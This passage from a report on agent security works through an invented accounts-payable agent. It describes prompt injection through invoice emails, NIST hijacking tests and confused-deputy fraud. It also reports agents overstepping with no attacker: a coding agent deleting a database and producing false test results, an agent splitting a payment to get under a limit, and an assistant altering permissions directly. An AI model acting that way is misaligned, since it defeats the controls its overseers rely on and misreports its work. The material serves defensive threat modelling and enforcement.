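| 7. Agent ecosystem | The people and services that the agent deals with | Someone manipulates the agent into misusing its tools |

Layer 6 applies to all the others. To show why attacks that cross layers matter, Huang describes an attacker who breaks into the servers (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's store (layer 2), which then corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). A team that examined each layer separately could miss this attack.

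Huang's list has 50 threats within layers and five across them. Thirteen belong to layer 7, and several of those, such as false ratings and manipulated prices, concern marketplaces for agents and do not affect a company that uses one agent for its own bills. Huang does not name prompt injection in any of the seven layers, but mentions it later as a danger for conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs. A developer who knows about the risk can place the fraudulent invoice under tool misuse in layer 7, but a newcomer might not find the risk from the layers alone.

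The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released in June for open peer review, expands the seven layers to ten. The alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying architecture. Layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge; layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution; and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. The new version gives more space to governance, but the extra layers mean more work for the user.

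The original MAESTRO is a synthesis by one specialist, Huang, who built it on a reference architecture he had already designed. He was also a core contributor to OWASP's *Agentic AI*, which recommends that practitioners note MAESTRO's extensions for agents. Agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence that either list of threats is complete.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. It groups techniques by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, and draws on real attacks and demonstrations by security researchers. A user can look up a suspected step in an attack and find a standard name and description for it. The catalogue is most useful once a team has drawn a diagram of its system and wants to compare its threats with known attacks.

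Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, counts nine ATLAS techniques relevant to agents, 15 OWASP threats and 39 MAESTRO threats. The documents described above list 17 and 50 threats for OWASP and MAESTRO respectively. Such totals depend on the edition and on what the person counting treats as a separate threat, so a longer list does not necessarily cover a wider range of threats.

### How often hijacking succeeds

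A list of threats does not show how likely each one is. The best-known measurement for agents is in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025). Agent hijacking here means prompt injection through material that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else.

NIST's staff used AgentDojo, a free test system from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack, with mock tools for the agent to use in each. In every test, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and comes across data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agents ran on the October 2024 upgrade of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best models at resisting such attacks in earlier AgentDojo tests.

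The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. NIST then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to design attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on other office tasks, to check that they worked beyond the original examples. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, including banking, even though they weren't designed for those settings.

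Both measurements used the same model, so the rise from 11% to 81% shows how much the result depends on the attacker's effort. A low score against old attacks is therefore weak evidence that the target will resist an attacker who studies it.

Repeated attempts also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% on one attempt to 80% when NIST allowed 25. If every attempt at every task had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would almost certainly succeed, so the 80% figure implies that some tasks were much harder to bring about than others. NIST recommends looking at each task separately because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

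These figures are out of date because the model is two years old. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year after the first evaluation, reports on a public contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They made over 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model. Some models were far more resistant than others, but the more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true.

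The contest does not show whether agents have become safer since the 81% result. Its main finding is that every model failed at least once, but each faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so this tells us much less than a success rate would. The contest also predates the strongest models of autumn 2026. Still, a company should plan for the possibility that its model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and for the consequences if it does.

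### A threat model of the accounts-payable agent

A drawing of this system shows three main trust boundaries: where outside text reaches the model, where the model's output reaches the payment tool, and where a request for more than $5,000 reaches the person who approves it. Another boundary surrounds the records of suppliers' bank accounts.

| Entry point | Boundary crossed | Harm | Mitigation | Test |
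|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an invoice email | Outside text to the model, then model to payment tool | $4,800 goes to a fraudster | A separate program pays only accounts on file | Attack a copy of the agent that has a dummy payment tool |
| Email asking to update a supplier's bank details | Outside text to supplier records | The fraudster's account becomes an account on file | The agent cannot edit the records, and a clerk phones the supplier on a known number | Send the agent such requests and check the records |
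| Several inflated invoices from a dishonest supplier | Model to payment tool | Losses exceed $5,000 without any approval | A weekly limit on payments to each supplier | Submit a series that exceeds the limit |
| Flood of invoices above $5,000 | Agent to approver | A tired approver accepts a false invoice | A cap on each person's daily approvals | Add known false invoices to the queue and count the approvals |

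The hidden instruction ranks first because anyone with an email address can try it repeatedly with almost no effort. The request to change bank details comes next because it would defeat the main mitigation for the hidden instruction. A person can find this connection between the two threats by imagining the attacker's next move.

The flood of invoices resembles an example in OWASP's guide, where an attacker sends thousands of minor requests to an expenses system until the reviewers approve fraudulent ones without reading them. A cap on daily approvals would delay some genuine payments, and the company would have to decide whether those delays are acceptable.

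In the test for hidden instructions, the team should record separately how often the model requests payment to the wrong account and how often the payment program allows it. If the model follows the hidden instructions in 20 of 100 attempts but the program blocks all 20 payments, the mitigation has worked in that test. NIST's results suggest adapting the attacks to the model in use and repeating each one, because a single round of old attacks could make the system look safer than it is.

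### Can ordinary developers do this?

Khoo and colleagues object to OWASP's guide, MAESTRO and similar approaches. They say that threat modelling is highly complex, especially for developers without cybersecurity training, and that the resulting controls rely heavily on human oversight.

OWASP partly accepts the first objection. Its guide says that formal methods can "impose cognitive barriers" on newcomers, so it follows none of them and offers the six questions instead. The questions are easy to answer, but for the accounts-payable agent they lead to playbooks containing about 65 measures, some of them repeated. A developer without training would struggle to choose among them.

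Other efforts try to reduce the difficulty. The Top 10 is a shorter place to start, and Security Boulevard mentions FinBot, an application on which security teams can practise attacking agents in a controlled environment. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, propose building MAESTRO into the automated process that developers use to test and release software. They write that companies already run agents in production without threat models for them, though they base this on conversations with security teams, not a survey. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, works through MAESTRO's layers for a flight-booking agent that has gained access to outside suppliers and employee records, which gives beginners an example to copy.

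Neither OWASP's guide nor Huang's article reports a trial in which developers used the method and someone checked what they missed, so neither shows that ordinary developers produce good threat models. Khoo and colleagues report no such trial of ARC either, so they cannot yet show that their alternative finds more threats. Their objection is most persuasive for organisations with many agents and few security staff. The threat model of the accounts-payable agent above needed only a simple drawing and four rows, but also someone who knew about prompt injection.

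The objection about human oversight is partly right. In OWASP's summary of its 17 threats, only three entries call for a person to approve or review an agent's actions. The others rely on measures such as limited permissions, isolated environments and automatic monitoring. But one playbook calls for explicit user approval whenever an agent uses a tool for a financial function, which for this company means every payment. That would remove much of the agent's benefit. ARC has the same weakness, since one of its controls has the user confirm every transaction. OWASP at least lists the overwhelmed reviewer as a separate threat.

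### When there is no attacker

A harder limit is that threat modelling grew out of defence against people with hostile intentions. OWASP describes it as analysing a system "from an adversarial perspective". But an agent can exceed its task without anyone tampering with it. A policy brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, distinguishes attacks, such as poisoning a model or hijacking an agent, from misbehaviour that occurs because developers have no technical way to guarantee reliable behaviour.

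The agent-specific schemes leave some room for harm without an attacker. Huang includes goals that drift from the intended purpose, and OWASP's summary of misaligned and deceptive behaviour covers agents that develop harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". But OWASP is inconsistent, because its longer description of the same threat involves attackers, as do two of the three worked examples. It also describes a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a real database and then produced false test results. OWASP lists this case under supply chain attacks, although its account mentions no attacker and no compromised component, so a developer looking for accidents could easily miss it.

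The gap affects the drawing as well as the list. Teams usually look for threats where something untrusted enters, but an agent can cause a problem without any untrusted input. In another invented example, the company tells its agent to avoid late fees. A genuine invoice for $7,000 arrives while the approver is on holiday, and the agent makes two payments of $3,500. No outsider is involved. Each payment is below the limit and goes to an account on file, so the separate program from the first row of the table would allow both.

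One remedy is to treat the model as an untrusted part of the system, whatever it has read. The boundary between the model and the payment tool then has to guard against the model's own mistakes as well as a stranger's instructions. For the $7,000 invoice, the payment program could add up all payments against the same purchase order before applying the limit. The team would also test the agent by giving it legitimate tasks with an obstacle in the way, such as an absent approver, and checking whether it bypasses the obstacle, instead of writing attacks.

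Ranking the risk of an attack also differs from ranking the risk that an agent oversteps in ordinary work. The likelihood of an attack depends on someone's motives and persistence, whereas a company can use tests and logs to estimate how often its agent oversteps, provided the behaviour is common enough to appear in them.

This remedy requires stating in advance what the agent may do. For payments, the company can list the permitted accounts, sums and purchase orders. But an agent investigating a failed software deployment may have good reason to read almost any file or restart almost any process, so its developers would find it much harder to say beforehand which of those actions go too far.

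## Identity and authorisation for agents

Rules about what an agent may do are of little use if a company's systems cannot tell which agent is acting and for whom. Systems often cannot tell because the agent is using someone else's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from 27 August 2026, says that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials to connect them to data and services. NIST based this on public comments and conversations with industry, not on a measurement of how common the practice is.

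Suppose the accounts-payable agent signs in with a clerk's password. The payment service records that the clerk sent $4,800 to a new account, and the record doesn't distinguish the clerk's payments from the agent's. A clerk could therefore blame the agent for a payment they made themselves, or be unable to prove that the agent made a payment recorded under their name. The agent can also reach everything else the clerk can, such as payroll files. Giving the agent a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person, keeps its payments from being recorded under the clerk's name. But if three agents share the account, the record doesn't show which of them made the payment.

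Another shortcut is to give an agent an API key, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. The key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who finds it in a configuration file or a log can call the service. Another is to run an agent on an employee's computer under the employee's account, which lets it act as that employee. Identity specialists have struggled with these problems for decades, and NIST warns in its post that agents will make them worse by working faster and trying more routes to a goal than a person would.

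### Five separate jobs

"Identity" is often shorthand for five jobs, and a company can do some of them well and others badly.

| Job | Question | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which agent is this? | The request comes from an agent registered as the invoice agent |
| Authentication | Is it really that agent? | The agent presents a credential that only it should hold |
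| Authorisation | May it do this? | The payment service checks whether the agent may pay $4,800 |
| Delegation | For whom is it acting? | The request includes proof that a clerk gave the agent this task |
| Audit | What happened? | A log stores both names, the amount and the decision |

Agents need both identity and authorisation controls. A company could authenticate its agent and still let it empty the bank account if it sets no payment limits. Even with tight limits, if five agents share one login, an investigator may be unable to tell which one made a payment.

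In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, would give an agent its own identity whether it is doing a job for the business or a task for one person. When it works for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both it and the person are permitted to do.

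Thakker gives the example of an agent that works for the business, sorting customers' support tickets. It can read the whole queue but change only labels and routing. An agent that changes computer infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so its requests carry that engineer's identity too. Thakker would also separate permission to propose a change from permission to apply it.

The accounts-payable agent could act for the business or for an individual user. If it pays bills overnight without anyone asking, it acts for the business and its log entries name no user, so the company needs a record of who owns the agent and answers for it. If a clerk asks it to process the morning's invoices, it acts for the clerk.

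### One delegated request

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) describes how an invoice agent can act for a user without borrowing the user's login. The coalition is an industry project whose contributors to the paper include staff of Google, Amazon and IBM. For the accounts-payable agent, the process could work like this:

1. The clerk signs in. The company's identity provider, which manages staff logins, checks the clerk's credentials and issues a signed digital record called an identity token.
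2. The agent proves its own identity. A separate service checks the running program and gives it a short-lived cryptographic credential, so the agent needs no password.
3. The agent asks for permission to do this task. It sends proof of both identities to an authorisation server, which returns a new token with limited powers.
4. The agent sends the new token to the payment service with the details of a payment. The service checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for it, and that both the clerk and the agent may make the payment.
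5. The service makes or refuses the payment, and logs both identities, the action, the decision and the version of the rules it applied.

The token from the authorisation server might contain this information:

| Part of the token | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The clerk | Identifies the person whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | The invoice agent | Identifies the agent making the request |
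| Audience | The payment service | Lets other services reject the token |
| Scope | Make payments | States the general kind of action |
| Authorisation details | Up to $5,000, for two named departments | Sets precise limits |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Limits the use of a stolen copy |

Several standards cover different parts of this process. OAuth 2.0 defines how to issue tokens that give limited access, so that a user does not have to hand over a password. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and provides the identity token in the clerk's sign-in. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines cryptographic identities for running programs, and a program called SPIRE can check the agent and issue its credential. OAuth Token Exchange covers the swap at the authorisation server and keeps the clerk and the agent distinct in the new token. Another extension, Rich Authorization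 Requests, supplies the format for the precise limits.

On each request, the agent can do only what its own limits, the clerk's and the token's all allow. Suppose the agent may pay up to $5,000 and the clerk may approve up to $20,000 for two departments. When acting for the clerk, the agent can pay up to $5,000, and only for those two departments. If a junior colleague with a $1,000 limit starts the session instead, the agent's limit falls to $1,000. An agent using a shared administrator's login would have the administrator's limit whoever started the session.

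Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a practitioner, proposes an even narrower permission. In its hypothetical example, an employee asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and her confirmation covers one request for one level of access to that dashboard. The system accepts the permission only once, and it expires if unused. If a fault interrupts the reply, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

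The same design would prevent an invoice agent from paying twice after a network fault, though a company might require the clerk's confirmation only for unusual payments.

### Keeping credentials from leaking

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A ten-minute lifetime limits the damage from a stolen token. NIST's post also recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession, a protocol that ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs the key too.

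A company can also keep the credential away from the agent by using a proxy, a program between the agent and the service that adds the credential to each request. Thakker recommends combining a proxy with short-lived credentials, but lists several ways to undo the benefit. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, the logs don't show which agent made a request. Moving secrets to a store on the same machine as the agent does not protect them. An agent with a ten-minute token may also hold a refresh token, which Thakker regards as a long-lived secret because the agent can exchange it for new tokens.

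None of these measures stops an agent from misusing access it is supposed to have. Thakker, quoted in Help Net Security, warns that a proxy that adds credentials to any request is itself "a confused deputy waiting for instructions".

### A second and a third agent

Suppose the company divides the work among several agents. The invoice agent calls a matching agent to compare an invoice with its purchase order. The order is in euros, so the matching agent calls a currency agent to get the exchange rate. Each called agent should receive a new token with only part of its caller's access.

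| Agent | Access | Lifetime of its token |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Read invoices, purchase orders and exchange rates; pay up to $5,000 | 10 minutes |
| Matching agent | Read one purchase order and exchange rates | 2 minutes |
| Currency agent | Read exchange rates | 30 seconds |

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrowing permissions at every step of a delegation chain and forbids any agent in the chain from exceeding the authority of the person or agent that delegated the task. For example, an attacker who takes over a currency agent can use its token only to look up exchange rates.

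Developers can easily lose this protection. The simplest way to build the chain is for each agent to forward the token it received, but then the currency agent holds a token that authorises a $5,000 payment. If each agent instead used only its own credentials, the purchase-order database would record a request from the matching agent, with no mention of the invoice agent or the clerk. An investigator would have to connect separate logs by timestamp, which becomes guesswork if the matching agent handles hundreds of invoices at once.

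The coalition's remedy is to keep the chain of delegation in the tokens and to put a shared reference number, called a correlation ID, on every log entry from the same piece of work. It also recommends limiting the length of chains. If someone withdraws a permission, every later permission that depends on it should lapse too. This works only if services receive notice of the withdrawal. A service that checks only the expiry time could accept the invoice agent's token for up to ten minutes after the company dismissed the clerk.

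Some problems remain even if every token is as narrow as it should be. The coalition warns that two agents together can do something that neither could do alone. An agent that can read suppliers' bank details but cannot send email might pass them to another agent that can. The currency agent might also return a false rate, causing the invoice agent to overpay. The log would correctly show that the invoice agent made the payment, and a good trace would lead back to the false rate. But the company would still have to decide whether the clerk, the invoice agent's owner or the currency agent's owner was responsible.

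If the currency agent belongs to another firm, the company may have no access to its logs and no control over which other agents it calls. The coalition says that, at a minimum, the company should limit the scope and lifetime of whatever it delegates to outside agents.

NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification in development that would carry information about authority along chains of people and agents and help reduce that authority at each step. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST that the identity and access systems agents rely on are still maturing, both in how organisations deploy them and in how organisations use them.

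### NIST's identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, proposed a project on agent identity and authorisation in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents, how to record their actions, and how to prevent or contain prompt injection.

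Two questions about authorising agents have no easy answer. The first is how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. The second is how to tell whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources. A user with permission to see each source might still learn something sensitive from the combination.

The proposal covered agents used inside organisations for office work, security and software development, and left agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Besides OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, its candidates also included the Model Context Protocol and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management). The Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools, and it uses OAuth for authorisation. SCIM automates creating, updating and removing identities across systems.

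The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update. NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and a switch from fixed review periods to continuous review of feedback.

The August post used the responses to describe current bad practice, including shared logins, long-lived keys, broad access and agents that run under users' own accounts. It also warns against relying too much on human approval. Attackers already send repeated login requests until a tired user accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can similarly train its user to click "allow". One alternative is for the user to approve a plan for the whole task in advance.

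On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, set out ten design tenets, with two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE as co-authors. Biometric Update groups them by theme instead of numbering them:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, separate from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation can trace it to whoever launched it.
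- An agent that works for someone else does so through delegation.
- Access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The policy on what an agent may do is separate from the agent's decisions about what to try.
- Access decisions are deterministic, which means that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.
- A tamper-evident log records the agent's actions, and the agent cannot alter it.

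An organisation applies the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, the environment it works in, and the data and tools it can use. The tenets cover consumer services as well as organisations' internal systems, so the project's scope has grown since February.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. The August post suggests some of the gaps. A shop's website may be unable to tell a customer from the customer's agent, especially if the agent has the customer's password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways of signing in, is in the early stages of developing credentials that would tie an agent to its user. NIST also says that specialists have yet to agree on standard ways to deploy agents, and how an agent is deployed affects how a service can identify it.

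NIST plans to demonstrate the tenets in organisational and consumer settings and then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series. The guide will describe example systems, how NIST built them and what it learned in the laboratory. Until then, companies have design goals from NIST but no tested system to copy.

### A more detailed industry version

The Coalition for Secure AI published its paper in March, seven months before the tenets, and its recommendations match most of them. The coalition recommends giving each agent its own identity, avoiding permanent access and keeping logs that nobody can alter. The paper is more detailed than Biometric Update's account of the tenets, and labels its recommendations "must", "should" or "may". These words have no legal force, because adopting the paper is voluntary.

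The coalition varies the controls with the agent's capability and potential harm. An agent that answers questions from public information needs registration, basic logging and a narrow service account. One that handles money and plans several steps needs the full set, including short-lived identities, explicit delegation and human involvement. The accounts-payable agent therefore needs the full set, even though its individual payments are small.

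For agents that need more assurance, the coalition would also tie the identity to the exact code and model. The developer signs a list of approved components, and software checks the running agent against it. If they do not match, the agent loses access to high-impact actions. This protects against an attacker who replaces the model but keeps the agent's credentials. However, if the list does not cover the agent's tools, a certificate could stay valid after those tools change.

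The coalition judges governance by whether a company can "prove control on demand". The company should be able to show from its logs which agents were active at a given time, what each could do, who it acted for, and which rules justified each action. An auditor could check this without judging how intelligent or autonomous the agents are.

The coalition tells organisations to eliminate shared accounts in the first of three stages of adoption. But it also describes a "crew" of agents that share a service-account identity and carry a group label. Unless the logs also distinguish the members, an investigator could trace a payment to the crew but not to the agent that made it.

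The coalition expects companies to extend their existing identity systems rather than build separate ones for agents, which is probably cheaper. In its August post, NIST also treats existing standards as the foundation. But the paper reports no trial of the complete design. Its invoice agent is an illustration, so it provides no evidence of how much fraud the controls prevent or how much they slow the work.

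### The confused deputy

The accounts-payable agent can pay the fraudster even when every step in the delegated request works correctly. The token is genuine and current, it names a real clerk and a registered agent, and the $4,800 payment is within its $5,000 limit. A plain authorisation check therefore passes, and the log accurately records that the agent made the payment on the clerk's behalf.

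This is the confused deputy problem. The fraudster needs no credential because the agent uses its own. Authentication identifies who sent the request to the payment service, but not who influenced its contents.

The coalition's sample rule for an invoice agent shows how easily a reasonable check can miss the fraud. The rule allows a payment only if it meets five conditions:

| Condition | The $4,800 payment |
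|---|---|
| The agent has the role of invoice agent | Passes |
| The user is an accounts-payable analyst | Passes, if the clerk has that role |
| The amount is no more than 5,000 | Passes |
| The supplier is on the approved list | Passes, if the invoice names a genuine supplier |
| The risk score is below 70 | Depends on how the company calculates the score |

The rule checks the supplier but not the bank account, so a payment to a new account goes through unless the account raises the risk score to 70 or more. Limiting payments to accounts on file would prevent this.

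Biometric Update reports that NIST proposes combining four of the tenets: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. Each would play a different role in the accounts-payable case.

Under delegation, the agent can make the payment only if the clerk has the authority to make it. If the clerk may not pay an unverified account, the agent may not do so on the clerk's behalf. The email does not extend the agent's authority, because its sender has no authority to delegate.

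Least privilege limits the agent to paying suppliers at accounts on file. If this limit existed only in the model's instructions, the model could follow the hidden text instead. Policy separation therefore puts the limit in a program that the agent cannot change. The program's decisions are deterministic because it only compares two account numbers, so an argument in the email cannot affect the result.

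Leaving out any of the four weakens the defence. A strict, separate program with a loose rule would approve the fraud every time. A good rule applied by another language model would be unreliable, because an attacker might manipulate that model too. Without proper delegation, the payment service could not determine whose limits to apply.

The February concept paper suggests another defence, which is to track where an agent's information comes from and use this in access decisions. If the account number were marked as coming from an email and not from the supplier records, the payment service could refuse the payment or refer it to a person. The surrounding software would have to track the number's origin, because the model cannot reliably do so. The coalition describes a related rule that bars an agent from contacting outside services after it has handled sensitive data, until it is cleared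 to continue.

The opinion piece in Biometric Update warns that asking a person to confirm a request means nothing if the agent can click "approve" itself. For risky requests, it recommends requiring something the agent cannot supply, such as a passkey or a fingerprint check, and recording exactly what the person saw. For the fraudulent invoice, the request should show the clerk that the account is new, because a message with only the supplier's name and $4,800 would look like any other bill.

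The same piece describes a test that involved no attack on the agent. A tester mentioned to an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was near. The assistant was supposed to file an access request, but it tried to change the permissions directly. A separate access check can block such an attempt too.

However, a token check normally covers one request at a time, so it would miss the $7,000 invoice that the agent paid in two halves. To catch the split, the company needs software that records the first payment and takes it into account when checking the second.

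## Checking and blocking actions while an agent runs

Catching a split payment is a job for runtime enforcement, in which software checks each of an agent's actions before it takes effect.

### The enforcement loop

Runtime enforcement puts a separate component between the model's choice of a tool and the call to that tool:

1. The model proposes an action, such as paying $4,800 to a particular account.
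2. The component intercepts the proposal before anything happens.
3. It evaluates its rules against the proposal and the context, which can include the user's task and the agent's earlier actions.
4. It allows the action, changes it (by removing a confidential attachment from an email, for example), holds it for a person's approval, or blocks it.
5. It logs the proposal and the decision, and the agent receives either the tool's result or a refusal.

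The agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else, so the component has to check every later proposal too.

A company can also check the logs against its rules after the agent has acted, which detects violations but cannot prevent them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats this as a fallback for cases such as another firm's agent, where the company can see logs but cannot insert a check. The paper also distinguishes enforced checks from voluntary ones. If the agent's own code decides when to call the checker, the agent can skip the call, so only a component that every action must pass through gives a guarantee.

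The company also has to decide what happens if the component breaks down. It can block all actions until someone repairs the component, or let the agent continue unchecked. According to the paper, only the first option is acceptable where a regulator requires guarantees. For the accounts-payable agent, blocking all actions means that bills will occasionally be late.

### A formal account of paths and policies

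*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that rules should apply to the sequence of actions an agent has taken, not only to its next action. Reading a database and sending an email are each harmless on their own, but an agent that reads a database and then sends an email may be leaking data.

An execution path is a sequence of steps, `P = (s_1, s_2, …, s_n)`. Each step `s_i` has a type `τ_i`, an input and an output. The type is "stochastic" for a call to a language model, "deterministic" for a call to a tool, and "composite" for handing work to another agent. A policy is a function of four things:

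```
π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]
```

| Symbol | Meaning | Accounts-payable example |
|---|---|---|
| `π_j` | Policy number `j` | A rule about changed bank accounts |
| `A` | The agent and its registered details | The invoice agent, its purpose and its owner |
| `P_i` | The path so far, up to step `i` | The agent has read an email and looked up an order |
| `s*` | The proposed next step, whose output nobody knows yet | Pay $4,800 to a given account |
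| `Σ` | Facts shared across tasks and agents | Bank accounts that changed this month |

The result is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce the decision.

A policy engine evaluates all the policies and combines their results into one score for the step:

```
v_i = 1 − (1 − π_1) × (1 − π_2) × … × (1 − π_m)
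```

Here `m` is the number of policies. If two policies return 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. The paper calls this the probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if the violations are independent, and they rarely are when policies cover related dangers. The score also grows with the number of policies. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a score of 0.65, which could block an action that none of them would block alone. The paper acknowledges this and recommends first running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done, and then switching them on.

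A decision function, `δ`, turns the score into an intervention. The engine lets the action pass, pauses it to give the agent a hint or ask a person, or blocks it and ends the task. The governance objective covers all of the organisation's agents:

```
maximise E[total u]   subject to   E[total v_T] ≤ B
```

`E` is the expected value, `u` is the usefulness of a task, `v_T` is the violation score at the task's last step, and `B` is the amount of risk the organisation accepts. The formula includes usefulness because an engine could otherwise reach a perfect score by blocking everything.

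Using the last step's score can miss earlier violations. After a fraudulent payment, the agent's last step might be a harmless report that it has paid the invoice. A policy that checks only for risky payments would return 0 for that step, and the task would count as free of violations even though the money had gone. A company could instead use the highest score on the path, or write policies that keep counting earlier violations.

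Simpler methods fit into the same framework. Ordinary access control is a policy that uses only the agent and the type of action. It returns 0 if the action is on the agent's allowed list and 1 if it isn't, whatever happened before. Instructions in a prompt make bad paths less likely but do not block any, so they are not a policy function.

The paper presents no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, its authors' company, but reports no measurements of how well the product works. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but nobody has calibrated them against real violations, so a risk limit of `B` = 0.1 does not yet correspond to a known number of violations. A company can still use the rest of the framework because, according to the paper, most of the policies organisations are likely to need are yes-or-no tests on a few recorded facts.

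### A rule for the changed bank account

Suppose the company now allows payments only to accounts on file, as earlier sections recommended, but also lets the agent update supplier records. A fraudster writes that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the record. When it then pays a $4,800 invoice, the money goes to an account on file, so the payment passes the check. The agent has permission for each step, and only the sequence is suspicious. A rule over the sequence could be:

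```
When:  the agent proposes a payment
If:    the agent added or changed the destination account
       after reading text from outside the company
And:   no employee has since confirmed the account
       by phoning the supplier
Then:  hold the payment
```

In the paper's notation, this policy returns 1 if `s*` is a payment and both conditions are true, and 0 otherwise.

| Step | Decision | What the engine records |
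|---|---|---|
| Read the email | Allow | The agent has read outside text |
| Change the supplier's account | Allow | The new account is unconfirmed |
| Pay $4,800 to that account | Hold | The payment is waiting for a phone call |

The engine can keep these facts in a short record and update it as the agent works, so it does not have to reread the whole path before each step.

A fraudster could send the bank details on Monday and the invoice on Friday. If the company starts the agent afresh each morning, Friday's path would not include Monday's email or the change to the account. The engine would have to keep the warning in the shared facts, `Σ`, until someone phones the supplier.

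Shared facts have to be up to date, but Kyvvu's product lets them lag briefly when many agents work at once. If two agents each propose a $3,500 payment for the same invoice at the same moment, both payments could pass before either appears in the running total. To prevent this, the engine should finish recording one payment against an invoice before it considers another.

A running total would also act too late on the $7,000 invoice, because it would hold the second $3,500 payment only after the first had gone out. Applying the $5,000 limit to the invoice's total instead of to each payment would hold both.

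Approvals need the same precision, so each one should cover one account, one amount and one invoice, and work only once. IETF's *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual proposal and not an adopted standard, points out that a general approval to pay does not stop a second valid message in which one important field has changed. The agent's token and mandate could both be valid even though the account number differs from the one the clerk saw.

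### AgentSpec: rules that interrupt an agent

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. The other responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result, and when the agent finishes.

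Wang and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of agent. The first, which writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%), according to the published table. The paper's headline figure is over 90%, which matches the table if one leaves out two categories of programming mistake in which the agent ran code without making the mistake. Most of the remaining misses were side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets through clues such as timing, and the rules caught only 3 of 25 of these.

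The second is an embodied agent, which acts in the physical world, in this case through a robotic arm. The rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions it carried out from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories. One rule, which accounts for 96 of the 250 hazardous cases, stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of things that may get wet. The list allows a houseplant, for example, but not a laptop. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks the robot completed from 58.6% to 54.3%.

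The third agent drives a vehicle. With the new rules, it passed every run in eight situations where it had previously broken a traffic rule, crashed or become stuck. Eight situations is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues took the rules from earlier work on the same situations.

In all three tests, the people who wrote the rules knew what kinds of danger the agent would face. The results show that fixed rules can prevent known dangers with modest drawbacks, but the results are much weaker evidence that such rules can prevent dangers nobody described beforehand.

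Checking a rule's conditions caused negligible delay. It took about 3 milliseconds for the code agent, whose tasks averaged 25 seconds, and 1 millisecond for the robot, whose tasks averaged 10 seconds. These times exclude the wait for a person to answer or a model to reconsider.

Writing rules takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write them. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving failures. For the robot, the paper reports that the rules found only 71% of the hazards and had a precision of 95.56%, meaning that share of their interventions was correct. It also describes 95.56% as the share of hazardous cases the rules stopped, but this is probably a mistake because it conflicts with the 71%.

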